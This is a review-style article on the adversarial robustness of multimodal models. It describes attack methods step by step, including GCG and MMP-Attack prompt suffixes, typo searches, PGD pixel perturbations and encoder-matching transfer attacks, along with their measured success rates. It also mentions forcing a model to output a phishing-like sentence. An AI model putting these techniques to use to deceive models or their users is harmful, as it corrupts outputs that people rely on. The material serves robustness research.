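# Adversarial robustness of text-to-image and image-to-text models on objects, attributes and spatial relations

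## The models, the three tasks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most early research studied models that handle one kind of data, usually images. Two newer families combine images with language. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or DALL·E 3, generates an image from a written prompt. An image-to-text model, such as GPT-4o, takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in words.

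An adversarial input is a prompt or image that an algorithm has altered to make a model err without changing what a human would consider the correct answer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) changed the pixel values in a photograph of grazing horses by at most 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The open model OpenFlamingo had captioned the original correctly, but it described the altered version as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. Such attacks differ from jailbreaks, which push a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden.

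### Text-to-image models

A text-to-image model has two main parts, a text encoder and an image generator. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the generator produces a picture conditioned on those vectors. An adversarial suffix, a string of optimised tokens that an attacker adds to the end of the prompt, changes the vectors and therefore the picture.

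The image generator is usually a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the form that underlies Stable Diffusion. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and restores it. They then added random noise to the latents of training images and trained another network to predict that noise. The network learns by minimising the average of

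‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, y is the prompt, τ(y) is the text encoder's output and ε̂ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, applies the network repeatedly, and passes the cleaned latent through the decoder to get pixels.

The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each position in the latent grid computes a weight for every token vector and takes in a weighted mixture of them, so different regions of the picture can depend on different words.

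Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the generator, but most later systems use a pretrained one. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, according to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023), and *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder. According to *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained on text alone, and FLUX.2 uses a large language model. In all of these systems, the encoder's weights stay frozen while the generator trains. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses a large language model as the encoder, and lists its grasp of multi-object relationships, counting and spatial reasoning among the reasons.

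### Image-to-text models

Image-to-text models commonly combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, a design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes as prevalent. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built an early open example, LLaVA, from CLIP's vision encoder and the language model Vicuna.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the LLaVA pipeline, which crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The vision encoder outputs a vector for each patch, and the connector maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors alongside the vectors of the question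 and writes its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the previous tokens. It never receives the pixels, so if a small change to them greatly changes the encoder's vectors, the language model has only the changed vectors to work from.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, first the connector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then the connector and language model together. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout, so it is the same one that anyone can download as part of CLIP. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL pretrained its vision encoder with a CLIP-style objective and then trained it together with the connector and language model. An attack computed on public CLIP weights applies exactly to LLaVA's encoder and presumably less well to one whose weights have changed.

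### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, whose training gives matching captions and images similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Similarity here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

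cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product a · b equals the cosine.

For each training batch of N image-caption pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N caption vectors, and the training program computes all N² similarities between them. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of true pairs and lower the N² − N similarities of wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per batch.

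An invented example with N = 2 and vectors of two numbers (real ones have hundreds) shows the arithmetic.

| Invented example | "a red bus" (0.80, 0.60) | "a bowl of soup" (0.96, −0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a red bus (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Photo of soup (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

For the bus photo and its own caption the sum is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96. Each photo is most similar to its own caption, but the soup photo also has a high similarity, 0.80, to the bus caption. CLIP divides the similarities by a learned number, the temperature, which began at 0.07, and converts each row into probabilities. The probability of the correct caption is about 91 per cent for the soup photo and more than 99.9 per cent for the bus photo. The loss falls as these probabilities approach 100 per cent, so most of the correction in this batch applies to the soup photo's row. CLIP does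 the same calculation for each column, to match captions to images.

Suppose an attacker makes small pixel changes that move the bus photo's vector from (0.60, 0.80) to (1.00, 0.00). Its similarity to "a bowl of soup" rises from 0.35 to 0.96, and its similarity to "a red bus" falls to 0.80. CLIP now ranks the soup caption first, although the photo still shows a bus.

### Objects, attributes and spatial relations

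Each of the three tasks has a text-to-image version and an image-to-text version. The questions in the right-hand column follow *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers both kinds of model.

| Task | Text-to-image model | Image-to-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Draw a bus | "What is in this image?" The answer must name the bus |
| Attribute recognition | Draw a red bus | Is the bus red? Yes or no |
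| Spatial reasoning | Draw a bird to the left of a vase | "Where is the bird in relation to the vase?" The options are left, right, above and below |

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks because the answer formats differ. An image-to-text model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent on balanced yes-or-no questions about colour, 25 per cent on the four-way spatial question and almost nothing on the open question about objects.

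To grade the generated pictures, Xu and colleagues used GroundingDINO, a detector that finds named objects and returns their coordinates, and judged left, right, above and below from those coordinates. For colours, they asked a version of LLaVA a yes-or-no question. Errors by these graders count as errors by the image generator. The spatial task also includes the object task, since a bird cannot be judged to be left of a vase if the detector finds no vase. A low spatial score may therefore partly reflect missing objects.

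### Accuracy, drops and success rates

Benign accuracy is the share of correct outputs on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share on adversarial inputs. The performance drop is benign accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. These measures can rank two models differently, as these invented figures show.

| Invented example | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance drop |
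|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model B | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

Model A is far more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice for a hostile setting. Model B's accuracy drops much less, partly because it started too low to fall by more than 40 points. The drop measures how much damage the attack does, and B's small drop means that nearly all of its errors were there before any attack.

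Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted, and its meaning depends on what a study counts. If an attempt counts only when it spoils a correct answer, the attack succeeds on 20 of A's 90 correct answers (22 per cent) and 2 of B's 40 (5 per cent), assuming that no wrong answer becomes right. If every wrong answer after the attack counts, the rates are 30 per cent for A and 62 per cent for B, and the order reverses. Schlarmann and Hein apply a stricter criterion to some of their attacks, which succeed only if the model's output contains the attacker's chosen sentence in full.

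### Kinds of attack

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that most increases or decreases some quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer. The attacker moves the pixels a little in the useful direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. That limit is the perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change, usually as a fraction of 255. For an image x with perturbation δ, Schlarmann and Hein define two goals, which in simplified form are:

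- untargeted: choose δ to maximise −log p(y | x + δ), where y is the correct text;
- targeted: choose δ to minimise −log p(ŷ | x + δ), where ŷ is text that the attacker has chosen;

in both cases with no entry of δ larger than ε. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error. A targeted attack needs a particular one and is harder. In a test on 100 images with a budget of 1/255, ten optimisation steps of the untargeted attack brought a standard caption-quality score down to 38.57, from 73.88 after a single step. The targeted attack had not succeeded once after ten steps; it reached 12 per cent after 100 steps and 83 per cent after 5,000.

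An attack's success rate also depends on its target and budget, so it is hard to interpret unless both are reported along with the number of steps. With 500 steps and a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo output "Please reset your password" for 51.66 per cent of images, but a longer false sentence about vaccination for only 4 per cent. At 4/255, the rates were 100 and 83.8 per cent.

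Most developers of commercial models do not publish weights, which is why *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes the white-box assumption as often too idealistic. One alternative is to send the model many queries and adjust the input according to its answers. Another is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the adversarial input on an open model, the surrogate, and gives it unchanged to the target model. In the strict form that *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) adopts, the attacker gets no output from the target and may replace only one token of the text. A successful transfer attack is good evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is weaker evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may be too unlike the target and an attack using the target's own gradients might still succeed.

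Optimised changes also differ from natural ones like blur, camera noise and rephrased prompts, which can lower accuracy without anyone searching for the most harmful version. Xu and colleagues test natural changes, such as pixelated photographs and prompts rewritten in Shakespearean English, separately from their adversarial inputs. Performance under typical natural changes is a poor guide to the worst case, because a model can handle ordinary noise well and still fail on a much fainter pattern that an algorithm has fitted to that model.

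With these distinctions in place, three questions can be put precisely:

- How far do adversarial inputs lower accuracy on objects, attributes and spatial relations, beyond the errors that models make anyway?
- Why do spatial relations come out worst, as Xu and colleagues found?
- Do newer models hold up better under attack, or do they mainly start from a higher benign accuracy?

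## Controlled experiments on image generators: optimised prompts

Many image generators use a text encoder that anyone can download. With that encoder, an attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt moves the prompt's vector, and so search for a harmful change without generating any images. Xu and colleagues made their adversarial suffixes this way on three open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle.

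### The objective

Each attack uses two prompts that differ in one object, attribute or relation. The source prompt might be "a photo of a dog" and the target prompt "a photo of a bird". The attacker leaves the source prompt unchanged and looks for a suffix that brings the vector of the combined text close to the vectors of the target prompt and of a target image, here a picture of a bird. Xu and colleagues generated the target image with the model under attack.

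They describe this goal in words. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, write it as a formula. In simplified notation, the attacker chooses the suffix s to maximise

cos(T(p + s), I(x\*)) + λ · cos(T(p + s), T(p\*))

where p is the source prompt, p\* is the target prompt, x\* is the target image, T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders, and λ is the weight of the second term.

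The attack includes an image term because prompts with similar text vectors can produce different pictures. Yang and colleagues filled 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" and compared the 400 results. Prompts with the same template often had similar text vectors even when their subjects differed, whereas the vectors of the generated pictures clustered by subject. A suffix could therefore move a prompt close to "a photo of a bird" mainly by matching its phrasing, and the picture might still show a dog. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack worked best with λ near 0.1 and became much weaker above that, so it relied mainly on the image term.

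Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, use a different score, with no image in it:

cos(H(p + s), H(p\*)) − cos(H(p + s), H(p))

H joins the encoder's vectors for all 77 token positions into one long vector. The subtraction matters because two prompts that differ in one word already have similar vectors. A suffix could therefore score well on similarity to the target while the prompt still described the source, and the second term penalises such suffixes.

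### Why tokens are hard to optimise

Tokens come from a fixed list, so they cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token suffixes.

Gradients can still narrow the search. A program can represent the token at one position as a list of 50,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. A single gradient of the score with respect to this list estimates how much the score would change with each possible replacement. The estimate is accurate only for very small changes to the list, and replacing a token is a large change. The two main methods handle this problem differently.

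### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) began as an attack on language models, where the suffix raised the probability that an answer would open by agreeing to the user's request. Xu and colleagues replaced that goal with similarity to the target prompt and image. Shahgir and colleagues give the steps of their own adaptation, with these settings:

1. Start with the source prompt and five suffix tokens.
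2. For each suffix position, compute the gradient over all possible tokens and list the five that promise the largest gain.
3. Make 512 copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose one suffix position at random and replace its token with one from that position's list.
4. Run the copies through the text encoder, compute their actual scores and keep the best copy.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

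The gradient only proposes candidates, and step 4 catches its mistakes by measuring each swap in full.

Five positions with five candidates each allow only 25 different swaps per round, so most of the 512 copies in this set-up must have been duplicates. Shahgir and colleagues also tried replacing several tokens at once, starting with all of them and falling to about a quarter. This variant succeeded in 26.4 per cent of 1,000 attacks, compared with 24.4 per cent for single swaps. They attribute the gain to CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order and grammar, but the larger choice of candidates could also explain it.

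### MMP-Attack

Yang and colleagues' method, MMP-Attack (for "multi-modal priors"), avoids testing hundreds of swaps. It gives each suffix position a free vector, which can take any value, and links it to a real token:

1. Give each of four suffix positions a free vector. By default, all four start at the vector of the permitted token most similar to the target word.
2. Replace each free vector with the nearest token vector in the vocabulary, so that the encoder receives only real tokens.
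3. Compute the objective and its gradient.
4. Move the free vectors along the gradient, as though step 2 had left them unchanged.
5. Repeat, and output the tokens from the best-scoring round.

Step 4 is called straight-through estimation. Rounding to the nearest token blocks the true gradient, because a slight movement of the free vector usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. The method ignores the rounding when it computes the update, so small movements can add up over several rounds until another token becomes the nearest.

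Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1) and the free vector starts at (0.90, 0.10). The encoder receives A because it is the nearest token. If each update moves the free vector by (−0.25, +0.25), it reaches (0.65, 0.35) after one round, where A is still nearest. After two rounds it reaches (0.40, 0.60), which is nearer to B, so the encoder receives B instead.

### One object swap in outline

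The invented figures below show one round of GCG on the swap from dog to bird, with λ = 0.1 and a four-token suffix. Letters stand for the tokens.

| Prompt | Similarity to the bird image | Similarity to "a photo of a bird" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog [a] [b] [c] [d] | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.250 |
| a photo of a dog [e] [b] [c] [d] | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.264 |
| a photo of a dog [a] [b] [f] [d] | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.281 |
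| a photo of a dog [a] [b] [c] [g] | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.248 |

The program keeps the third prompt, with token f, and computes new gradients from it. Token g raises the similarity to the target prompt most, but the image term outweighs that gain.

After the last round, the attacker gives the finished prompt to the image generator for the first time. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt can produce different pictures, and a fair test needs several. If a picture shows a bird and no dog, the suffix has steered the generator to the target. A picture may also show both animals or neither. If it shows neither, the suffix has removed the source without producing the target, which some studies would count as a success.

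### How well object swaps work

Yang and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five objects (car, dog, person, bird and knife) and generated 100 pictures per pair. They counted a success only when an object detector found the target and not the original. MMP-Attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4 per cent on version 2.1. With four random tokens in place of the optimised suffix, the rates were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, so nearly all of the effect came from the optimisation.

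On version 1.4, the original object disappeared from 92.0 per cent of pictures, about ten points more than the success rate. The strict definition excludes these extra cases because the attack removed the original without producing the target.

Some of these prompts may not be fully adversarial, because the suffix can change what a human reader would expect to see. Shahgir and colleagues found that their algorithms tended to put the target word in the suffix. A reader of "a backpack in a forest" followed by "cabin" could reasonably expect a cabin. When the researchers banned the target word, the search found synonyms or assembled the word from smaller pieces, and it worked as well as before. Yang and colleagues removed the 20 tokens closest to the target word from the vocabulary, but a suffix for "car" could still contain a make of car.

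Yang and colleagues report that adding the target word to the source prompt does not produce the swap, so the suffixes do more than name the target. In one case, a four-token suffix turned a car into a bird, but none of its tokens did so when added alone.

### Asymmetric swaps

Replacing one object with another can be far easier than the reverse. Shahgir and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun and attacked Stable Diffusion 2.1 ten times per pair, with five pictures per attack. An attack succeeded if most of its pictures matched the target sentence, as judged by an image-to-text model that they had checked against human labels. All ten attempts to turn a swan swimming in a lake into a horse failed, while nine of ten succeeded in the other direction. The direction mattered less for some pairs. Swaps between a man and a woman reading in a library succeeded in 70 per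 cent of attempts in one direction and 50 per cent in the other, and swaps between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

A language model's estimate of how natural a target sentence is had almost no correlation with success (r = 0.05), although Shahgir and colleagues had first expected more natural targets to be easier to reach. Two other measures predicted success better.

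The first is the base success rate, which is how often the generator draws the target sentence correctly with no attack at all, measured on 64 pictures. The second compares both sentences with a baseline in which a blank token replaces the noun, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake". Attacks succeeded more often when the target was nearer to the baseline than the source was. For a blank in an aquarium scene, for example, Stable Diffusion strongly favours a turtle over a fish. Attacks from fish to turtle succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and attacks from turtle to fish never did. (The printed formula for this measure labels source and target inconsistently, but its verbal definition and the aquarium case both fit this reading.)

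The table gives average success rates for the 100 handwritten pairs and for 1,000 pairs that Shahgir and colleagues derived automatically from photo captions. A base rate of at least 90 per cent counts as high.

| Base success rate of the target | Nearer to the baseline | Handwritten pairs | Caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Target | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| High | Source | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Low | Target | 17.4% | 12.9% |
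| Low | Source | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| All pairs | | 26.4% | 18.9% |

An average success rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs a study includes, and this may partly explain why Yang and colleagues report rates three times as high. They used five common objects in plain prompts, while Shahgir and colleagues included scenes that Stable Diffusion draws unreliably even without an attack.

Colours were especially hard to change. Attempts to make "a red car on a city road" blue failed every time, and changing a backpack between red and purple or a swan between black and white was also difficult. Other adjectives, such as "sleeping" and "roaring" for a lion, were easier to change in at least one direction. Shahgir and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

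### Typos and character search

A simpler attack adds typos to the prompt. Xu and colleagues used it only on the object task, as an untargeted attack that succeeds when the object fails to appear.

The difficulty is to keep the meaning intact. Changing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and a generator that then draws a car has made no mistake. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) documents such cases in an attack that could change two characters per prompt. With no further limits, the search often produced captions with a different meaning, and Stable Diffusion correctly drew what they described. The paper concludes that attacks of this kind need a rule against creating new English words. (Its main subject is a text encoder trained to resist such edits.)

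Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, combine spelling changes with a suffix. Their attack has no target. It looks for the edited prompt whose CLIP vector is least similar to that of the original, in two stages:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidates and keeps the best, replaces three characters in the prompt. Each alteration either changes one of the replaced characters again or restores it and edits a different position.
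2. The best candidates become starting points for a Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a suffix of three characters one at a time, completes unfinished suffixes at random to estimate their value, and spends more effort on the promising branches.

Xia and colleagues call the attack black-box because it uses no gradients and does not access the image generator. But it needs the output of the generator's text encoder for every candidate, so it would not work in this form on a model with a hidden encoder.

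They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts of the form "A photo of [class name]" for 1,000 classes, and with longer, more detailed prompts. On the short prompts, the similarity between the edited and original text fell to 0.185, compared with 0.522 for the strongest of the four earlier attacks they tested. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, fell from 0.279 to 0.149. On the long prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.318 to 0.253, while the earlier attacks hardly changed it. This is presumably because longer prompts give the encoder other words to rely on.

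The spelling changes caused most of this damage. On short prompts, they alone lowered the CLIP score to 0.163, while the suffix search alone lowered it only to 0.259. Some of the damage may reflect lost meaning, because three changed characters can make a short class name unreadable. Xia and colleagues report no test of whether people could still understand the prompts, and they do not measure accuracy on objects, attributes or relations.

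Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness comes fundamentally from its CLIP text encoder. They show that an attacker can cause severe errors through that encoder alone, but they tested no other encoder. A generator that uses T5 might fail on the same misspellings. Testing their conclusion would require attacking similar generators that differ only in their text encoders.

### Success rates on the three tasks

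Xu and colleagues ran GCG and MMP-Attack on all three tasks. The success rates on their surrogate models were as follows.

| Attack and task | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenDalle | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, objects | 51.2% | 50.0% | 30.8% |
| GCG, objects | 78.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| GCG, attributes | 64.2% | 11.7% | 19.5% |
| GCG, spatial relations | 91.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| MMP, objects | 52.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
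| MMP, attributes | 15.5% | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| MMP, spatial relations | 67.0% | 77.1% | 75.0% |

GCG has the higher rate in every comparison, whereas Yang and colleagues found MMP-Attack more successful than a method based on GCG. That method succeeded in 43.2 per cent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 29.9 per cent on version 2.1. It came from an attack with a different purpose and used only text vectors, while Xu and colleagues also gave GCG the image target. The objective and the choice of pairs may therefore matter as much as the search method.

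On all three models, both methods succeed most often on spatial relations, then objects, then attributes. The low rates for attributes agree with the failed colour swaps of Shahgir and colleagues, although GCG reaches 64.2 per cent for attributes on Stable Diffusion 2.

### Does a spatial success steer the picture?

The high spatial success rates could mean that a suffix easily changes "left of" into "right of". They could also mean that the models often get the relation wrong, so that almost any change to the prompt, or none, would produce a wrong image. Xu and colleagues define two goals, losing the source and producing the target, and describe GCG and MMP-Attack as targeted, but they do not specify which outcome counts as a success in their rates.

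They did limit the attack to pairs for which the model could draw both the source and the target. This safeguard is weaker for relations than for objects. A model that draws a relation correctly in one picture out of three can pass such a check by luck and then fail on the next picture without any attack.

Figures from another part of the benchmark suggest that ordinary errors could account for a large part of the spatial success rates. On a different set of spatial prompts, with no attack, OpenDalle failed 66.0 per cent of the time and Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 89.6 per cent. These rates are not far from GCG's success rates of 83 per cent on OpenDalle and 91 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2. The comparison is rough, since the prompts and one of the model versions differ, and the check must have removed some of the hardest pairs.

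Requiring the target relation to appear would not fully solve the problem, because a generator that ignores the words "left" and "right" but draws a bird and a vase side by side will produce the opposite arrangement about half the time. Steering is also unlikely to work better on relations than on objects, since Shahgir and colleagues found that attacks rarely reach a target that the generator seldom draws on request.

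This problem is smaller for objects. In Yang and colleagues' test, the original object was missing from only 1.6 to 5.0 per cent of pictures with no suffix and 2.4 to 5.4 per cent with a random one. Xu and colleagues' success rates for relations have no similar control, which would require generating pictures from the same prompts again with fresh noise, once with no suffix and once with a random suffix. The object rates are therefore reasonable evidence of what optimisation can do, but the spatial rates are better treated as an upper limit on the damage the suffixes caused.

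### Other text encoders and hidden weights

These experiments cover several versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenDalle, and their methods rely on CLIP. They do not show how well a suffix would work on a generator that encodes the prompt with T5 or a large language model. T5 has no matching image encoder, so an attacker could not compare its vectors directly with a target image's and would need a text-only objective or a different kind of target. If a generator combines CLIP with T5, a suffix optimised on CLIP alone may leave much of the original meaning in T5's vectors, though an attack on both encoders at once might still succeed.

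The rates above measure what an attacker can do with the exact encoder that the generator uses, so they are neither an upper nor a lower limit for a model with hidden weights. A commercial model may have a different encoder or tokenizer, or may rewrite the prompt before encoding it. The evidence is mixed even between versions of Stable Diffusion. Many of Yang and colleagues' suffixes worked on a second version, but those of Shahgir and colleagues did not.

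For the benchmark's test set, Xu and colleagues kept only the prompts that had succeeded on a surrogate: 681 for objects, 813 for attributes and 1,354 for spatial relations. If some of the spatial successes were failures that would have happened without the suffix, this selection favoured relations that image generators often get wrong anyway.

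## Controlled experiments on picture-reading models: optimised images

With pixels, unlike tokens, an attacker can follow the gradient directly. The standard way of doing this is projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the output that the attacker wants. Each round of PGD then has three steps:

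1. Run the altered image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
2. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. If a value has moved further from the original than the budget ε allows, set it back to the limit.

As a formula:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)), x − ε, x + ε)

Here x is the original image, xₖ is the altered image after k rounds, L is the loss, and sign keeps only the direction of each gradient (+1 or −1). The clipping in step 3 is the "projection" in the method's name. The program also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255.

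With a budget of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, a pixel's red value can move from 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. If α is 3, two rounds can raise the value to 126. If the gradient is then −0.0004, a higher value would lower the loss, so the attacker adds 3 to get 129, and clipping reduces this to 128. The value stays there until the gradient changes sign.

A gradient of −0.4 would have produced the same move, because the move depends only on the gradient's sign. This suits a budget that limits each value separately, because an attacker gets the largest total effect by using the full allowance on every value, including those that matter little. The small effects add up, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If one level of brightness changes the loss by only 0.00001 per value on average, moving all of them by one level in the right directions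 changes it by about 1.5.

### Matching a target image or forcing a sentence

Attackers of image-to-text models mostly use one of two losses. The first concerns only the vision encoder. The attacker picks a target image and reduces the distance between the two images' vectors:

L = ‖v(x + δ) − v(x\*)‖²

where v is the vision encoder, δ is the change to the pixels and x\* is the target image. The language model then receives vectors like those of the target image and should describe that image instead.

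The second loss concerns the whole model and a chosen sentence ŷ:

L = −Σ log p(ŷₗ | ŷ₁ … ŷₗ₋₁, q, x + δ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence, and each term measures how unlikely the next token is under the model, given the question q, the altered image and the preceding tokens. The gradient passes back through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder to reach the pixels.

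The sentence loss can target exact words, but it takes more computation and fits the image to one question. In the four models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), the vision encoder contained between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, optimising through the encoder alone took about 100 seconds per image, while optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

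Encoder matching gives less control over the wording of the output, but its effect does not have to depend on the question. In one example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an altered image made MiniGPT-4 describe a robot playing in a field, and the model also answered follow-up questions in the same conversation incorrectly.

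### First results in 2023

Schlarmann and Hein ran untargeted attacks on OpenFlamingo, using the model's full weights, 500 optimisation steps and 1,000 examples per test. They tested it on two sets of photographs with human captions (COCO and Flickr30k) and two sets of questions about photographs (OK-VQA and VizWiz).

| Test of OpenFlamingo | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
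| COCO captions (CIDEr score) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr score) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

CIDEr measures how much of a caption's wording also appears in human captions of the same photograph, with extra weight for unusual words. The worst possible score is 0, and good captions can score above 100. When Schlarmann and Hein randomly shuffled human captions among the photographs, the average score was 3.01. Captions generated for COCO photographs attacked at 4/255 scored lower than this, so they fitted worse than captions written for other pictures.

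At a perturbation limit of 1/255, the attack removed most of the model's accuracy on both benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about 33 points on OK-VQA and about 15 on VizWiz, where it had started below 18 per cent.

OpenFlamingo can also take example images with captions before the final image. Four examples raised the unattacked COCO score to 94.56 but gave almost no protection, since altering only the final image still reduced the score to 11.30. The examples also gave the attacker more pixels to alter. With a budget of 1/255, the attack that forces "Please reset your password" succeeded on 53.2 per cent of images when it changed only the final image and on 86.0 per cent when it also changed the examples.

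### AttackVLM

Zhao and colleagues developed AttackVLM for models whose weights the attacker cannot see. They paired ImageNet photographs with random COCO captions as targets and ran 100 steps of PGD on a surrogate model with a budget of 8/255. One version moved the photograph's vector towards the caption's text vector, and the other towards the vector of a picture that Stable Diffusion had generated from the caption.

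On one of the CLIP surrogates, the original photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions, and the generated pictures had 0.313. Slightly altering the photographs to match the generated pictures raised their average to 0.302, and altering them to match the captions raised it to 0.570. By CLIP's measure, slightly altered photographs of something else therefore fitted the captions better, on average, than pictures generated to illustrate them. The computation took less than a second per image.

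The higher score did not carry over to other models. Zhao and colleagues gave the altered photographs to six image-to-text models and measured how similar each answer was to the target caption. Answers about unaltered photographs already score around 0.4, so the effect of the alteration is the increase above that baseline.

| Similarity of the answer to the target caption | BLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA |
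|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.388 |
| Matched to the caption | 0.483 | 0.443 | 0.397 |
| Matched to the generated picture | 0.755 | 0.522 | 0.400 |
| Matched to the picture, then refined by queries | 0.846 | 0.614 | 0.542 |

Matching the picture worked better than matching the caption on all six models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the caption version overfits to the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that other models do not share. Neither version had much effect on LLaVA until the researchers added queries.

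The query stage replaces the missing gradient with an estimate. The attacker sends the model 100 copies of the image, each with a different small random change, and records how much closer each answer comes to the target caption. In simplified notation, the estimate is

g ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σ [S(x + σδₙ) − S(x)] · δₙ

where S is the similarity between the model's answer and the target caption, δₙ is the n-th random change, σ is its size and N is the number of copies. Changes that raised the similarity count positively, changes that lowered it count negatively, and the sum points roughly where the true gradient would. Later methods transfer much better without any queries.

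### Attacks on the vision encoder alone

Zini and colleagues applied the encoder loss to recent open models, with full access to each encoder. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with other photographs as targets and ran each attack for 50 steps. They asked each model for a one-sentence description, which a separate language model judged. A targeted attack succeeded if the description matched the target photograph, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it no longer matched the original. Their budgets of 0.05 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, correspond to about 13/255 and 51/255.

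| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 | Untargeted, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Making these models produce any wrong output was far easier than making them produce one the attacker had chosen. In 2024, *Chain of Attack* reached the same conclusion for transfer attacks on LLaVA and other models.

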